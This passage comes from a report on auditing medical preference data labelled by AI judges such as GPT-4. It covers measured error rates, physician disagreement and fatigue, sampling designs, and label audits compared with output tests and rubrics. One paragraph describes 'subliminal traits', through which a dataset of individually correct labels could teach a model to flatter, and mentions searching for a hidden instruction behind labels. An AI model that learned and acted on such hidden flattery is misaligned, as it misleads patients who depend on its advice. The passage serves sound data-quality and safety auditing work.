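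This figure could be off in either direction. The reviewers saw GPT-4's scores and explanations, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. But the team deliberately included pairs with close scores, which are harder to label than the typical training pair. The reviewers included researchers and graduate students as well as clinicians. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected pairs to test reward models and kept them out of the training data, so the review didn't correct the roughly 100,000 examples that developers train on.

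Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues paid $120 to have GPT-4 choose between answers to real patients' questions for Hippocrates, their family of open medical models from Turkey. In *Hippocrates* (2024), they report having two doctors make 250 of the same choices with the same instructions. GPT-4 matched one doctor 68.9% of the time and the other 83.6%, while the doctors matched each other 70.8% of the time. They concluded that GPT-4 could potentially replace costly annotation by doctors.

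The figures also imply that GPT-4 contradicted both doctors on no more than about 9% of the choices, or 13% of those on which the doctors agreed, because it could match at most one doctor when they disagreed. That is a respectable result for a 2024 judge, but 9% of all 15,258 examples would be almost 1,400 labels, and the developers don't report whether the errors clustered on any topic.

In *SafeMed-R1*, a Chinese team (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had 160 physicians check all 362,130 of its exam-style questions with written reasoning, instead of a sample, over two months. They report that 81% needed no edits, 16% needed revision and 3% were beyond repair. At least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items the team kept, which comes to about 3,900 approvals per physician. Even if the physicians had done nothing else for two months, they would have had only about five minutes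 for each approval. Nine in ten of the physicians were residents. The project shows that an organisation able to recruit on this scale can review every item, but quick reading may miss errors that a slower audit of a sample would catch.

Other checks have measured error rates on narrower tasks. For *DR.EHR* (2025), a medical student reviewed 831 terms that a model had extracted or inferred from 50 hospital notes, and accepted 85% of them. Because the terms came from only 50 notes, they are weaker evidence than 831 independent examples would be.

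These results vary too much to supply a typical error rate, and most of the models used as judges are old. They do suggest that auditors of synthetic medical data should expect error rates of 10 to 20%, at least with models of that generation. At those rates, a few hundred pairs give a useful estimate, and auditors don't need the very large samples required to show that a rate is under 0.1%.

### Disagreement and fatigue

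Clinicians often disagree, partly because of the questions they are asked, and a developer might reasonably doubt whether their verdicts can correct anyone else's. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians tagged whether each choice in a clinical case promoted or violated values such as the patient's autonomy, and agreed only 59% of the time. They usually disagreed about whether a value was at stake, and seldom about whether the choice promoted or violated it. An audit should get better agreement by asking concrete questions, such as whether a patient needs to be seen tonight.

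An audit can also detect large errors within a stratum even if the clinicians are unreliable. Suppose each clinician judges a label wrongly 20% of the time. In the heart-attack stratum, where 80% of labels are wrong, a clinician would flag about 68% of the labels there. In a stratum with perfect labels, the same clinician would flag 20%. Sixty pairs are plenty to tell these two strata apart. The clinician could never distinguish an error rate of 1% from zero, because the share flagged would rise only from 20% to 20.6%. Because clinicians disagree, an audit should not be used to certify that labels are nearly perfect, but it is still worth using to look for topics on which the judge is mostly wrong.

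A clinician may tire and start to skim by the fiftieth pair of the day. Short sessions help, and so does spreading the known pairs through the day. If a reader starts to miss planted errors, the auditor can stop the session and have someone else repeat the recent readings. Sampling also helps, because a clinician can judge 60 pairs more carefully than 4,000.

### Unexpected topics and invisible traits

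Stratified sampling finds the errors about heart attacks only if someone thinks to make heart attacks a stratum. An emergency physician would probably include them, along with stroke, sepsis and fever in young infants, but nobody can list every way an AI judge might go wrong.

Software can group all 100,000 questions by similarity, and clinicians can read five pairs from each of 100 groups. If 80% of the labels in a group are wrong, five pairs will almost certainly include an error, and if 45% are wrong, the chance is still 95%. If the clinicians find even one error, they would read 55 more pairs from that group. The auditor can also add groups in which two AI judges disagree, or in which users have complained about a model's advice. This plan will often miss weaker faults, since five pairs have only a 41% chance of including an error when 10% of the labels are wrong. Any affordable audit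 would probably miss a fault limited to a dozen pairs that share an odd phrase.

Subliminal traits are a more serious limit, because a clinician could read every pair and approve each one correctly while the model still learned to flatter from the set as a whole. Clinicians have no good way to catch this in an audit, so the developer needs other tools, such as the automated search for a hidden instruction that would explain the labels, or a trial run that trains a small model on the data and compares its answers before and after. The developer can detect simpler patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, with statistics that take no clinician time.

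### Audits compared with output tests and rubrics

A developer with 100 clinician hours could use them to test the finished model instead of auditing labels. Nazar and colleagues note that most human evaluation in the field already examines models' answers rather than the data behind them. That priority is sensible because an output test can catch bad advice from any source, including pretraining and the instructions around the model. An audit of labels can't show that the wrong labels affected the model.

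If the wrong labels in the heart-attack example raise the share of reassuring answers from 5% to 17%, as calculated earlier, about ten of 60 test answers on these symptoms would be bad. Testers would need roughly 105 answers from the model before training and 105 after to have an 80% chance of showing that training had made the advice worse. At five minutes an answer, one clinician could read them in about 18 hours, close to the 20 hours that two clinicians need for 60 pairs. On this rough comparison, neither method clearly takes less clinician time, and both depend on choosing the right topic.

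The audit gives a stronger signal for each item read, because 80% of the labels are wrong but only 17% of the answers are. Five pairs would be enough to reveal a problem, and the developer could act before paying for the training run. When several teams use the same dataset, as happened with UltraMedical, one audit can serve them all, whereas every new model needs new output tests. An audit can also help trace the source of bad advice that a test has found.

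Clinicians can probably correct more labels per hour by writing rubrics than with either of the other methods. A clinician can write "a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor the same day" in a few minutes, and an AI judge can apply it to every pair about infant fever. In ClinAlign, physicians edited machine-written rubrics one by one, but the gain over the unedited versions was small. Clinicians' time may therefore be better spent on a few rules for dangerous topics than on every question. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, and the judge may misapply it. To check whether a new rule worked, clinicians could blindly review sixty pairs labeled before and after it was added.

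Nobody seems to have compared output tests, rubrics and label audits for an equal number of clinician hours, so how to divide the time is a matter of judgment. For a model that is about to reach the public, output tests should come first. Clinicians could next write rubrics for the emergencies and drug doses they already know to be risky, and audit a sample of the labels on those topics. The remaining hours would go to the thin sample across 100 groups, which is most likely to reveal faults that the tests and rubrics weren't designed to catch.
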